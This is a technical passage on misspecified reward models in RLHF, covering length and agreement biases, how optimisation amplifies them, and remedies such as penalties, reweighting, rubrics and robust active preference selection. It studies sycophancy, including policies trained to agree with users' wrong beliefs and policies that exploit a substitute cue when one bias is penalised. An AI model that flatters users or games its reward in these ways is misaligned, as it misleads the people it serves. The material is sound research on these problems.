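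The correction did not reliably fix the bias towards agreeing with the user. On one collection of reasoning tasks, it cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong users from 37% to 16%. But on questions that the reward model would have got wrong on its own, it also cut agreement with users who were right, from 57% to 17%. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on maths, the correction raised agreement with wrong users from 76% to 89% and lowered agreement with right ones from 96% to 28%.

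Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement with the user is hard to separate from useful signals. Users are often right, so agreeing with them is some evidence of a good answer. A linear classifier trained on the activations could distinguish long answers from short ones almost perfectly in the newer models. It did little better than chance at distinguishing agreement with a right user from agreement with a wrong one. Because the activations don't cleanly separate these two kinds of agreement, lowering the score for one also lowers it for the other.

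They also class sensitivity to style as entangled. All five reward models gave somewhat higher or lower scores to answers that sounded like a particular language model. The correlations averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.37 for one pairing. The evidence for this classification is weaker, though, because a linear classifier detected style about as well as position in some models, and removing one direction reduced detection of style to near chance in most models, as it did for the simple biases.

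### Where the bias could come from

In open preference datasets, annotators chose the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs, according to figures that *Patterning in Practice* takes from earlier work. This could be because people like long answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates would result if the longer response's reward were higher by about 0.24 to 0.53.

A reward model could also learn to favor longer responses if nobody cares about length. Suppose the better response in each pair has a reward that is higher by 1, so people pick it 73% of the time, and it is also the longer one in three quarters of pairs. People then pick the longer response 62% of the time. Given enough data, a reward model that can measure quality learns a weight of 1 for quality and zero for length from these labels. A model that cannot measure quality learns a weight of 0.47 for length, for the same reason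 that layout got credit for correctness in the two-feature example.

| Explanation | People's choices when quality is equal | More comparisons of the same kind | A more capable reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators favour the cue | Favour the cue | Bias stays | Bias stays |
| Cue goes with quality, and the model can measure quality | No preference | Bias shrinks | Little change in the limit |
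| Cue goes with quality, and the model cannot measure quality | No preference | Bias stays | Bias shrinks |

Only the last row is feature misspecification in the sense used so far. If annotators favour the cue, a reward model that also favours it has learned their choices correctly, and the error is in using those choices as the target. The middle row is ordinary sampling error, unless the cue and quality always vary together in the data.

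The most direct test is to show people pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the cue. The best available evidence on agreement comes close to this test. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

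Annotators may still prefer agreement because they find it more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake and think the answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Having other people label the same pairs would test this conjecture and, if it is right, would also be a cheap remedy.

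In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had language models score responses on 89 criteria and rank the same responses according to Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. They then fitted a linear reward to the rankings. With Gemma 3 12B as the judge, the weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Because the fit also included criteria for accuracy and helpfulness, Gemma's positive weight is less likely to reflect a correlation between sycophancy and quality, though errors in the scores could mean the fit did not fully account for quality. The judges were AI systems, whose biases as labellers are a separate subject.

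Skywork's two Qwen models allow a rough test of the effect of capability, because they share a training pipeline and differ mainly in size. The larger model agreed with wrong users less often (24% against 43%) and was less affected by hedging and position. Its accuracy fell slightly more when the correct answer was long (14 points against 12). These results fit the view that capability explains agreement and data explains length bias. Data curation also seems to have reversed the direction of the length bias. However, this is only one pair of models, and the agreement test used different questions for each model because Fein and colleagues removed those it could not answer.

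Limited capability cannot fully explain agreement with the user either. Skywork-Qwen-8B ranked the correct answer first on every question in that test, then switched to the user's wrong answer on a quarter of them. In those cases, the user's suggestion outweighed the information the model had about which answer was correct.

### How optimisation amplifies a small tilt

Shapira and colleagues work out what happens when developers train a policy on such a reward. Recall that the policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), where β is the weight on the KL penalty. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this.) Divide the responses to a prompt into those that agree with the user's false belief and those that correct it. Then

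odds of agreement after training = odds before × m₁/m₀,

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing responses and m₀ is the same average over its correcting ones.

If the reference policy agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing response scores 0.5 too high, training raises agreement to 29% at β = 1 and to 97% at β = 0.1. A reference policy that almost never agrees is safer only while the penalty is strong. If it agrees 0.1% of the time, the same error barely changes agreement at β = 1 but raises it to 13% at β = 0.1.

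With a strong penalty, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on which group has the higher average score. With a weaker penalty, rare high scores matter more. Suppose agreeing responses all score 1, while correcting ones score 0 except for an excellent 5% that score 3, so the agreeing group has the higher average. Starting from an even split, agreement rises to 58% at β = 1 but falls to 26% at β = 0.5, because the policy produces the excellent corrections much more often.

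To see how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or challenges a right one. They had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question, and scored them with three public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then had a different language model write N responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher on average and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

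The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The two sets of instructions probably produced differences in tone as well as in agreement, and tone may have affected the reward scores. At least one prompt, which asked for the model's favourite colour, had no correct answer. The figure also means that correction scored higher on most prompts, so whether optimisation increases agreement overall depends on the mix of prompts and the size of the gaps.

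### A fitted reward that contradicts the average strength of preference

If a Bradley-Terry model can reproduce people's choices exactly, the gap in average score between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that people prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues use an example with four responses to show that the two can differ when no scores fit the choices exactly. Responses A and B agree with the user, while C and D correct the user's mistake. The compared responses are drawn from a reference policy that produces A, B, C and D 10%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the time.

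| Pair | Share of mixed pairs | People pick the agreeing response | Log-odds | Fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 12.5% | 41% | −0.35 | 40% |
| A and D | 4.2% | 13% | −1.94 | 50% |
| B and C | 62.5% | 36% | −0.59 | 47% |
| B and D | 20.8% | 98% | 3.89 | 58% |
| Weighted average | | 48% | 0.32 | 48% |

People also prefer D to C 94% of the time, so their choices form a cycle in which B beats D, D beats C, and C beats B. The best-fitting scores are −0.27 for A, 0.02 for B, 0.15 for C and −0.28 for D. The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the fitted reward favours correction by 0.07.

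The disagreement arises because the fit has to match how often each response wins overall, as in the Borda count result. Adding the conditions for A and B cancels the comparisons between those two, so the model must also match how often agreeing responses win against correcting ones. They win 48% of the time, slightly less than half, so the fitted reward favors correcting responses. The average log-odds, which measure strength of preference, favor agreeing responses because the 98% for B over D counts for much more on that scale.

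In this case the error makes the policy less sycophantic. Training on the fitted reward lowers agreement from 60% to 58% at β = 1 and to 33% at β = 0.1. But the labels are arbitrary. If C and D were the agreeing responses, with the same numbers, people would prefer correction by 0.32 on average, and training on the fitted reward would raise agreement from 40% to 67% at β = 0.1. More comparisons would not correct the error, because these are the scores at unlimited data.

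Shapira and colleagues prove that the fitted reward favours agreement whenever the average log-odds in favour of agreement are large enough relative to the model's errors on mixed pairs. Here those errors average 17 percentage points, which is far too large for the guarantee to apply.

### Penalties, reweighting and rubrics

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from responses that agree with the user when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a prompt, β ln(m₁/m₀). In the example where agreeing responses all score 0.5 too high, this penalty is exactly 0.5, and agreement stays at 20%. They did not test the penalty in training. Applying it requires a program that can detect when the user is wrong and when a response agrees, and one that does so reliably already computes much of what the reward model lacks.

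The linear correction takes little compute and has few visible side effects. With the corrections for length, position and hedging all applied, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. It is less clear how much the correction improves the answers people see. When each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to maths questions, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the four newer models changed by no more than 0.2 points.

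*Patterning in Practice* reweights the training pairs instead. It targets RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. The correct answer has the more elaborate style on the Easy split and the plainer style on the Hard split. The method perturbs a trained reward model many times and records which training pairs' losses rise and fall together with the loss on each split. It then gives more weight to pairs that should improve performance on the Hard split and worsen it on the Easy split.

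Accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. When both answers had the same style, accuracy fell slightly, from 70.6% to 69.1%. The reward model therefore relied less on style but did not get better at judging content. On chat questions, the bias nearly disappeared, as Easy accuracy fell from 91% to about 66% and Hard accuracy rose from 30% to about 66%. Accuracy on Hard coding questions did not change.

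The one serious side effect was that Easy accuracy fell from 96% to 52% on requests that a chatbot should answer instead of refusing. The researchers traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a much longer answer to a short refusal. The method had treated these pairs as examples of length bias and cut their average weight to 0.27. Restoring their weights to 1 removed about two thirds of the loss without reducing the gain on Hard. A more detailed target, with separate goals for each subject, avoided the problem, but the gain on Hard was smaller (10.2 points) and the loss on RewardBench 2 grew from 1.4 to 4.3 points.

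Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. The resulting weights also worked on smaller and larger models of the same family, but on a Llama model the gain on Hard was only 2.8 points. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, since RM-Bench was both the target and the test.

In Gaebler and colleagues' rubrics, each criterion has its own visible weight, so a developer who finds a positive weight on sycophancy can make it negative. To score sycophancy, a language model compares a response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. This avoids penalising a response for agreeing with a user who happens to be right, which the linear correction failed to do.

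They tested this by asking models to rate a text out of five after the user said they liked or disliked it. For each weight setting, they selected the highest-scoring responses from a fixed pool and trained a model to imitate them. Stronger penalties on sycophancy substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings for all three models, including on a kind of text left out of training. Some gap remained, partly because the scores are noisy. The main drawback is that a judge has to score every response on dozens of criteria. It is also unclear how well the rubric would work if a policy could search for responses that exploit the judge.

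Another test used labels that favoured job recommendations fitting gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary neural reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with rubrics changed little. The rubric can record that a model treats men and women differently, but not which of them it favours, so a reward fitted to it could not learn the stereotype directly. The missing feature is useful here because the labels contain a preference that the developers don't want. The reward could still learn some of the stereotype through other criteria that correlate with it.

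### When suppressing one cue strengthens another

All of these remedies target a named cue. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that optimisation may then exploit a different cue. They trained a small Llama chatbot on Skywork-Llama-8B's scores minus a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
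|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that benchmark would have considered the penalty a success. The model's stated confidence also predicted less reliably whether it was right. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes.

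The second-cue explanation is plausible because hedging takes words, and Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model penalises hedging heavily. But shorter answers leave less room to work towards a fact, so the length limit may directly cause some of the lost accuracy.

A small calculation, in the linear setting that Lamparth and colleagues use for their proofs, shows why the side effect is hard to predict. Measure length and confidence in standard deviations, and suppose they are normally distributed in the reference policy's answers with correlation ρ. If the reward is w_L × length + w_C × confidence, training raises average confidence by

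(w_C + ρw_L)/β.

Suppose w_L = 1, w_C = 0.5 and β = 1, and a correction sets w_L to zero. If longer answers tend to be less confident (ρ = −0.5), the correction raises the increase in confidence from 0 to 0.5, but if they tend to be more confident (ρ = 0.5), it lowers the increase from 1 to 0.5. The reward model and the correction are the same in both cases, which differ only in how length and confidence are correlated in the starting policy.

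Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version. They construct four reference policies, and the same correction leads to a different result with each one. The results are a clean success, a success with a side effect, a substitution and an overcorrection. Every score computed on a fixed set of test answers is the same in all four cases, even if the test uses the true reward. As with the spinning robot arm, the harm appears only in the trained policy's behaviour.

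When Lamparth and colleagues pooled answers to many prompts, a calibration by Huang and colleagues cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a system choosing among answers to one prompt depends on the correlation within that prompt, which the calibration changed from 0.09 to −0.23 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. The linear correction brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five reward models, but the answers AllenAI-Llama-8B selected with the correction won only 46% of length-adjusted comparisons against those it selected without it.

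Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases. None reported enough to show that a method had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere, and 13 did not measure the effect on a policy's true performance at all. They recommend optimising against the reward before and after the correction, with at least two reference policies, and measuring length, confidence and agreement in the resulting answers.

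Agreement belongs on that list because it is linked to length. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the responses that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter on average. A length penalty could therefore encourage agreement, although it did not do so significantly in the Llama experiment. Measuring all three would reveal a shift from one to another, but not a shift to an unmeasured cue.

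## Choosing informative comparisons with a wrong model

The public reward models in the length tests learned from comparisons that their developers had already collected. Because labels from people are expensive, a program can instead use the answers so far to choose the next pair to label. This method, called active selection, often reaches a given accuracy with far fewer labels. But the reward model then influences its own comparison distribution. When its features are wrong, the limiting weights depend on which pairs look informative under the wrong model.

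### Expected information gain

The usual criterion for choosing a pair is expected information gain. The program keeps a probability for each possible set of weights, as the robot arm's Bayesian learner did. For a candidate pair, let p_θ be the probability that the person picks the first option if the weights are θ, and let p̄ be the average of p_θ over the program's current beliefs. The expected information gain is

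H(p̄) − (average of H(p_θ)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H measures the uncertainty of a choice in bits. Suppose only two sets of weights are still possible, and they are equally likely. If one predicts that the person picks the first option 90% of the time and the other predicts 10%, then p̄ is 50%, H(p̄) is 1 bit and the gain is 0.53 bits. If both predict 50%, the answer is just as hard to guess, but the gain is zero because either answer would leave the two sets equally likely.

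Some programs use simpler rules. Uncertainty sampling picks the pair closest to a tie under the current model. D-optimal design picks pairs whose feature differences would most reduce overall uncertainty about the weights. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) found that D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random selection with all five reward-learning methods tested.

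*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports that, in a simulated human–robot system, reducing the preference error to 10% took 958 random questions, 563 chosen by information gain, or 413 chosen by a method that looks for pairs near the preference boundary. This reduction in questions depended on the reward model. With a linear model, the error levelled off above 10% even under the best selection method, while a more flexible model kept improving.

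### Using the wrong model twice

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that active learning uses the model both to select the data and to interpret it. A wrong model can therefore harm both steps.

For example, in the maths answers from the start, people value the first worked example at 1 and any further ones at 0, while the reward model multiplies the number of examples by a single weight w. Every pair compares an answer without examples to an answer with some. In use, the answer with examples has one or two equally often, and w converges to 0.61 as the number of random pairs from this mix grows.

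Now let a program choose how many examples the second answer has, from one to ten. Once its beliefs about w are fairly narrow, the expected information gain for x examples is roughly proportional to

x²σ(xw)(1 − σ(xw)),

which is largest when x is about 2.4/w.

1. If the first few labels suggest w = 1, the program asks about two examples. It predicts that people will pick that answer 88% of the time, but they pick it 73% of the time, so w falls towards 0.5.
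2. At w = 0.5, the program asks about five examples. People still pick that answer 73% of the time, so w falls towards 0.2.
3. At w = 0.2, the best number would be 12, so the program asks about ten from then on, and w converges to 0.1.

The model now predicts the answers to the selected questions perfectly, because σ(10 × 0.1) is 73%, the true probability. On the pairs that come up in use, it predicts 52% and 55%, but the true probability is 73% for both. Its average KL divergence from people's choices on those pairs is 0.079, compared with 0.010 for the model fitted to random pairs.

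The selection rule works well when the model is right. If every example were worth 0.5, the program would settle on five examples, and each label would carry about 3.4 times as much information about w as a label on a random pair. The estimate would still converge to 0.5.

### Random and informative questions about gambles

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, measured this harm in a simulated preference study. Each question offers a gamble that wins an amount G with probability p and otherwise loses an amount L. The alternative is no change. The learner assumes expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability. The value of the gamble is then

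V = pG^α − (1 − p)L^α,

and the person accepts it with probability σ(V). The only unknown is α, which lies between 0 and 1.

The simulated people actually followed cumulative prospect theory, which psychologists consider a better description of such choices. They distorted probabilities and weighted losses one to two times as heavily as gains. Sloman and colleagues set the parameters so that no value of α could reproduce the choices.

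Each of 1,000 runs selected 100 questions, either at random or by information gain, from a set of 200 randomly generated gambles. Error measured how poorly the fitted model predicted responses to all 200 gambles (the negative log-likelihood). Choosing questions at random led to lower final error than choosing them by information gain. In a control where people did follow expected utility theory, both methods came close to the lowest possible error, and information gain got there sooner.

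Selection by expected information gain can rank a useful question last, such as whether to accept an even chance of winning or losing $10. V is zero for this gamble for every α, so every version of the model predicts that people accept half of the time, and the expected information gain is exactly zero. A person with mid-range prospect-theory parameters would accept only about a third of the time, so people's answers would be good evidence against the model.

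Bad questions are only part of the explanation. Sloman and colleagues also fitted straight lines to data from quadratic curves. In that setting, the most informative questions don't depend on the answers, so a worse mismatch cannot lead to worse questions. The bias still grew with the mismatch, and it also did when they restricted the range of questions in other ways. Unrepresentative data harms a misspecified model regardless of what made the data unrepresentative.

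Modeling people's answers as noisier reduced the harm from informative questions. In the gamble study, the researchers replaced σ(V) with σ(0.1V) in the learner's model but not in the simulated people, and the disadvantage of informative questions shrank. In the straight-line simulations, a large enough increase in assumed noise removed the disadvantage. The increase worked almost as well with the questions chosen under the old assumption, so most of the protection came from less confident predictions rather than better questions.

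The remedy slows learning because each answer then has less influence. It also requires a limit on the weights, because in an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, multiplying every weight by ten exactly undoes the factor of 0.1. This could not happen in the gamble model because α cannot exceed 1.

### Moral choices with missing features

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, found less harm. They simulated people who choose, for example, which of two patients should get a kidney. For each setting, they fitted a linear model to up to 50 comparisons, tested it on 1,000 others, and averaged the results over 50 simulated people. They compared random questions with two active rules, one that uses information gain and one that picks the pair closest to a predicted tie.

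| What the linear model gets wrong | Active selection compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Both active rules are more accurate |
| Some features are missing | The active rules' lead shrinks as more features go missing |
| The importance of one feature depends on another | Both active rules are more accurate if such interactions are few relative to the number of features |
| People follow a small decision tree | Information gain is slightly more accurate with many features; both active rules are similar or worse with few |

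Active selection by information gain also kept its advantage when people made random mistakes in comparing the two patients, even at high noise levels. It lost that advantage in most cases where the weights varied from one question to the next. Keswani and colleagues class large modelling errors as neutral, meaning that active selection neither helps nor harms. The clear failures occurred when there were many features and people changed their preferences after many questions, because the program kept relying on outdated answers.

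There are a few likely reasons why the gamble study looks worse. Keswani and colleagues counted correct predictions, which depend only on the relative sizes of the weights, whereas the log-likelihood also penalises misplaced confidence. With at most 50 questions, sampling error was probably still large, so faster learning could make up for some bias. The missing features also seem to have been independent of the visible ones. Because a program cannot select on features it lacks, they would have stayed independent in the selected pairs and acted much like noise.

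Real features are often correlated. In the layout example, the program could not tell agreeing pairs from conflicting ones, but it could recognise the topic of a question. If clear answers are usually correct on one topic and usually wrong on another, a program that selects mostly questions on one topic changes q, which changes the weight on layout.

### Misspecification amplification

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, show how much error can grow when the options met in use differ from those in the training data. Let C be the density ratio, the largest factor by which any option is more common in use than in training. Suppose one of the available models is within ε of the truth for every option, so its average squared error is at most ε² on any mix. Even with unlimited data, least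 squares can still choose a model whose average squared error in use is as high as Cε², an effect they call misspecification amplification.

For example, suppose one kind of option makes up 1% of the training data and only two models are available. Model A is off by 0.05 everywhere. Model B is exactly right on the common options and off by slightly less than 0.5 on the rare ones. Model A's average squared error in training is 0.0025 and model B's is slightly lower, so least squares picks B. If only the rare options come up in use, C is 100 and the error is almost 0.5, compared with 0.05 for model A.

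In the lower bound of Lee and colleagues, even the best available reward model had a large error on some rare options. Here a good model is available, but least squares selects B because its perfect score on the common options outweighs its large error on the rare ones.

Active selection can increase C because it concentrates on unusual pairs. In the maths example, the share of questions about pairs that come up in use shrinks toward zero, so C grows without limit. A high C also reduces the effective amount of data. At C = 100, a guarantee that would require 1,000 labels from the right mix requires about 100,000. Collecting more labels makes up for this loss of effective data, but it doesn't remove the amplification.

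Amortila and colleagues propose disagreement-based regression, which compares two models only on the options where their predictions differ by at least some threshold, such as 3ε (0.15 in the example). Models A and B differ by that much only on the rare options, where A is better, so the method picks A. With unlimited data, its average squared error in use is at most 17ε², whatever C is, which is lower than the worst case for least squares when C exceeds 17. However, the method has to consider every pair of available models and does not appear to be computationally tractable. The theory also does not cover comparisons, only numerical measurements.

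### When two errors add up or cancel

The density ratio ignores the direction of the errors. Tang and colleagues include it by splitting the error into three parts. Let f* be the truth, f̄ the available model with the lowest error in use, and f̂ the model fitted to the selected data. The average squared error in use is then

E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)].

The first part is misspecification bias, which no choice of questions can change. The second is estimation error, which covers the noise from having few labels and the shift caused by unrepresentative ones. The third is positive if these two errors tend to point the same way, which Tang and colleagues call error amplification, and negative if they tend to point in opposite directions, which they call de-amplification.

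Suppose the true value for some option is 0 and the best available model, f̄, gives 1. If the fitted model gives 1.5, its squared error is 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25. If it gives 0.5, its squared error is 1 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.25, which is lower than f̄'s squared error of 1. Averaged over all the options met in use, though, de-amplification can at most cancel the estimation error, because f̄ is by definition the available model with the lowest average error.

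Their selection rule, R-IDeA, gives each candidate question a score that is the product of three factors:

- the expected information gain;
- a representativeness factor, which is higher if adding the question would make the questions so far more like the options met in use;
- a de-amplification factor, which is higher where the fitted model disagrees with a second model. The program trains this second model to fit the same answers while differing from the first, and uses it as a stand-in for f̄.

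Tang and colleagues tested the rule on three simulated tasks without preferences, which were fitting a straight line to a curve, locating sound sources and choosing when to take blood samples. With a wrong model, R-IDeA had the lowest error in all three. In the straight-line task, choosing questions by information gain alone did worse than choosing them at random, but combining information gain with representativeness did better than random. In the other two tasks, R-IDeA's questions were the least representative of any method's, so its success there cannot be explained by their resemblance to the options that come up in use.

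It is less clear that de-amplification explains R-IDeA's advantage. In the straight-line task, the third part of the error is always zero, because otherwise shifting the best line slightly would improve its fit. R-IDeA's advantage there must come from lower estimation error. Amplification also depends on the direction of the disagreement, but the de-amplification factor depends only on its size. Tang and colleagues argue that a large enough disagreement guarantees the right direction, but this is not true in general. If the truth is 1, the best model gives 0 and the fitted model gives 3, the disagreement is three times the best model's error, yet the two models err in opposite directions.

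The rule's performance also depends on its settings. With a low weight on representativeness, it did worse than random questions on the blood samples and on a more strongly curved version of the straight-line task. With a high weight, it did worse than random questions on the sound sources. Tang and colleagues leave the choice of settings to future work, so a developer who does not know the truth has no reliable way to choose them.

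### Mixing in random pairs and reweighting

A simpler precaution is to draw some of the pairs at random from those that arise in use. If these random pairs make up a share s of all the questions, C cannot exceed 1/s, so a share of one half keeps C at 2 or below. However, each label then gives less information on average. If every worked example really were worth 0.5, making half of the pairs random would lose about 35% of the information that active selection provides.

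However, a low density ratio does not guarantee a good fit. When people value only the first worked example, making half of the pairs random raises the limiting weight only from 0.10 to 0.11. The pairs with ten examples still dominate because their feature difference is large.

Reweighting fixes this. The program weights each comparison by how common such pairs are in use, divided by how often it selected them. Pairs with ten examples never come up in use, so they get a weight of zero, which returns the limiting weight to 0.61 but discards half of the labels. In less extreme cases, reweighting makes the estimate noisier. Suppose two kinds of pair are equally common in use, but the program picks one of them 95% of the time. After reweighting, 1,000 labels give an estimate only about as precise as 190 labels on randomly chosen pairs would.

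It also requires that the probability of selecting each pair be known, and that it be above zero for every pair that matters. A program that always asks the highest-scoring question does not meet this condition. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) instead draws each pair at random, with probabilities that depend on the current uncertainty. The task is to learn which of several AI models answers a given prompt best. When no scores fit the preferences exactly, the paper defines the target as the closest Bradley-Terry scores for each prompt, regardless of which pairs the program chose, and corrects the estimates for bias.

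In simulations and on three datasets of language-model evaluations, this method identified the best models with fewer comparisons than uniform sampling did. However, Roy and colleagues measure regret relative to the closest Bradley-Terry scores, so choosing the wrong AI model counts as a success if those scores rank it first.

Other methods change the criterion for choosing questions. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) picks the question with the best worst-case information gain over all processes within a set distance of the assumed model. Someone has to set that distance, and with no limit the worst-case gain is zero for every question. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the likelihood with a more robust loss, both for learning from answers and for choosing questions. This method did about as well as the standard one when the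 model was right and tended to do better when the model was wrong.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, correcting the program's beliefs before it selected any questions gave an average advantage of 13.0% over standard active selection after five questions. However, asking only about the features the teacher had neglected provides no information about how to trade them off against the others.

### Pairs from the policy, and pairs held back

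When a chatbot is in use, the options are the answers that its trained policy gives. Developers do not know these in advance, but they can sample from the current policy and collect new labels as it changes. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether active selection improves on this approach. They trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO, using labels from AI judges. The active method chose the prompts on which the policy's answers varied most, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in implicit reward.

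Active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs from the same policy, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did help when training was unstable. On a harmlessness task, random selection lowered the average benchmark accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model by 10 to 12 points with two of the judges, because some runs collapsed, while active selection left accuracy almost unchanged. The study tested only one active method and did not deliberately vary misspecification, so it shows that random pairs from the policy can be a strong baseline, but not that they correct wrong features.

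Sampling comparisons from the policy means collecting new labels whenever the policy changes. It can also leave too few bad answers in the data, as probably happened to McKinney and colleagues. Drawing pairs from a wider range of answers reduces that risk but leaves fewer labels for the policy's current answers.

Developers can check the fit on random pairs held back from training, whatever method selects the other pairs. In the maths example, the weight of 0.1 looks perfect on the pairs that the program chose. On random pairs from use, it predicts that people pick the answer with examples 54% of the time on average, but they pick it 73% of the time. With 100 such pairs, this gap is more than four standard errors. Smaller gaps take more labels to detect, and a gap of 5 percentage points needs about 400 to reach two standard errors. Training on the held-back pairs would weaken the check.

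Testing on held-out random pairs reveals only errors that affect predictions on such pairs, so it would miss the wrong sign in the layout example. Finding that error requires pairs matched on correctness, which a program cannot select if it cannot measure correctness.

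## Comparisons labelled by biased AI judges

Active selection reduces the number of labels developers need, and having a language model choose between the two responses instead of a person makes each label cheaper. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that such labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. They trained one policy on labels from a Google model and another on human labels. People preferred the first policy's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, and the second policy's 73% of the time. When people compared the two policies' summaries directly, they picked each policy's equally often.

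A language model used in this way is called an AI judge, and its choices depend on things that should not matter. Lee, Phatale and colleagues found that the order of the responses affected the label, so they showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Stronger judges are less sensitive to order, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that one of the better judges it tested still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed. Length matters too. Of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026), three preferred longer answers, one preferred shorter ones and one was roughly neutral.

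Asking the same judge several times does little to correct its errors, because they are not independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, taking the majority vote of five answers raised a small judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

If people follow the Bradley-Terry model, we can describe a judge with extra preferences by

P(judge picks A over B) = σ(xᵀθ + wᵀa),

where x is the difference in the features that people care about, w is the difference in the features that sway only the judge, such as length or position, and a is the list of weights on them. A reward model fitted to these labels without w has a missing feature. Adding length to the reward model would not help here, because the model would then learn the judge's preference for length and pass it on to the policy, as it would with human annotators who favour long answers.

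### Discrepancies that cancel until someone selects the pairs

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, define the judge's discrepancy on a pair z as

δ(z) = q(z) − p*(z),

where q(z) is the probability that the judge picks the first option and p*(z) is the probability that a person does. The effect on the reward depends on the average product of the discrepancy and the feature difference,

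b = E[δ(z)x(z)].

This follows from the equation for the limiting weights. At the true weights, the predicted probabilities equal p*, so with the judge's labels the left side of the equation is b. If b is zero, the true weights solve the equation and the fit recovers them, even if the judge is wrong about every pair.

Suppose people value each correct point in an answer at 1 and do not care about length, while an AI judge adds 0.5 to the longer answer in each pair.

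| Better answer is | Lead in correct points (x) | People pick it | Judge picks it | δ | δ × x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 1 | 73% | 82% | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Shorter | 2 | 88% | 82% | −0.063 | −0.126 |

Suppose the first kind makes up 59% of the calibration data, which developers use to compare the judge with people. The products then cancel, and a reward model fitted to the judge's labels on this mix learns the right weight, 1 per correct point. But the second kind has twice the feature difference, so a program that selects informative pairs will favour it. If 90% of the selected pairs are of the second kind, then with the same judge b is −0.105 and the weight converges to 0.78.

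With one feature, this is only shrinkage, but with several, each weight can shift by a different amount.

Calibration, the usual check on a judge's probabilities, would not guarantee a correct weight even before selection. A judge is calibrated if people pick an option 82% of the time across all the pairs where the judge gives it a probability of 82%. In the example, this happens when the first kind makes up 42% of the pairs, and the weight then converges to 0.89. Calibration makes the discrepancies average to zero, but a correct weight requires the products of the discrepancies and the features to average to zero.

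### Information about people and information about the judge

Du and colleagues therefore fit the human reward and the judge's bias together. Human labels follow σ(xᵀθ) and judge labels follow σ(xᵀθ + wᵀa), with the same θ in both.

In the example, let w be 1 when the better answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter. The judge's log-odds of picking the better answer are then θ + a when it is longer and 2θ − a when it is shorter, and both equal 1.5. If all the labels come from pairs where the better answer is shorter, θ = 0.75 with no bias fits them as well as θ = 1 with a = 0.5. Labels on both kinds of pair determine θ and a, because adding the two equations gives 3θ = 3, so θ = 1 and a = 0.5.

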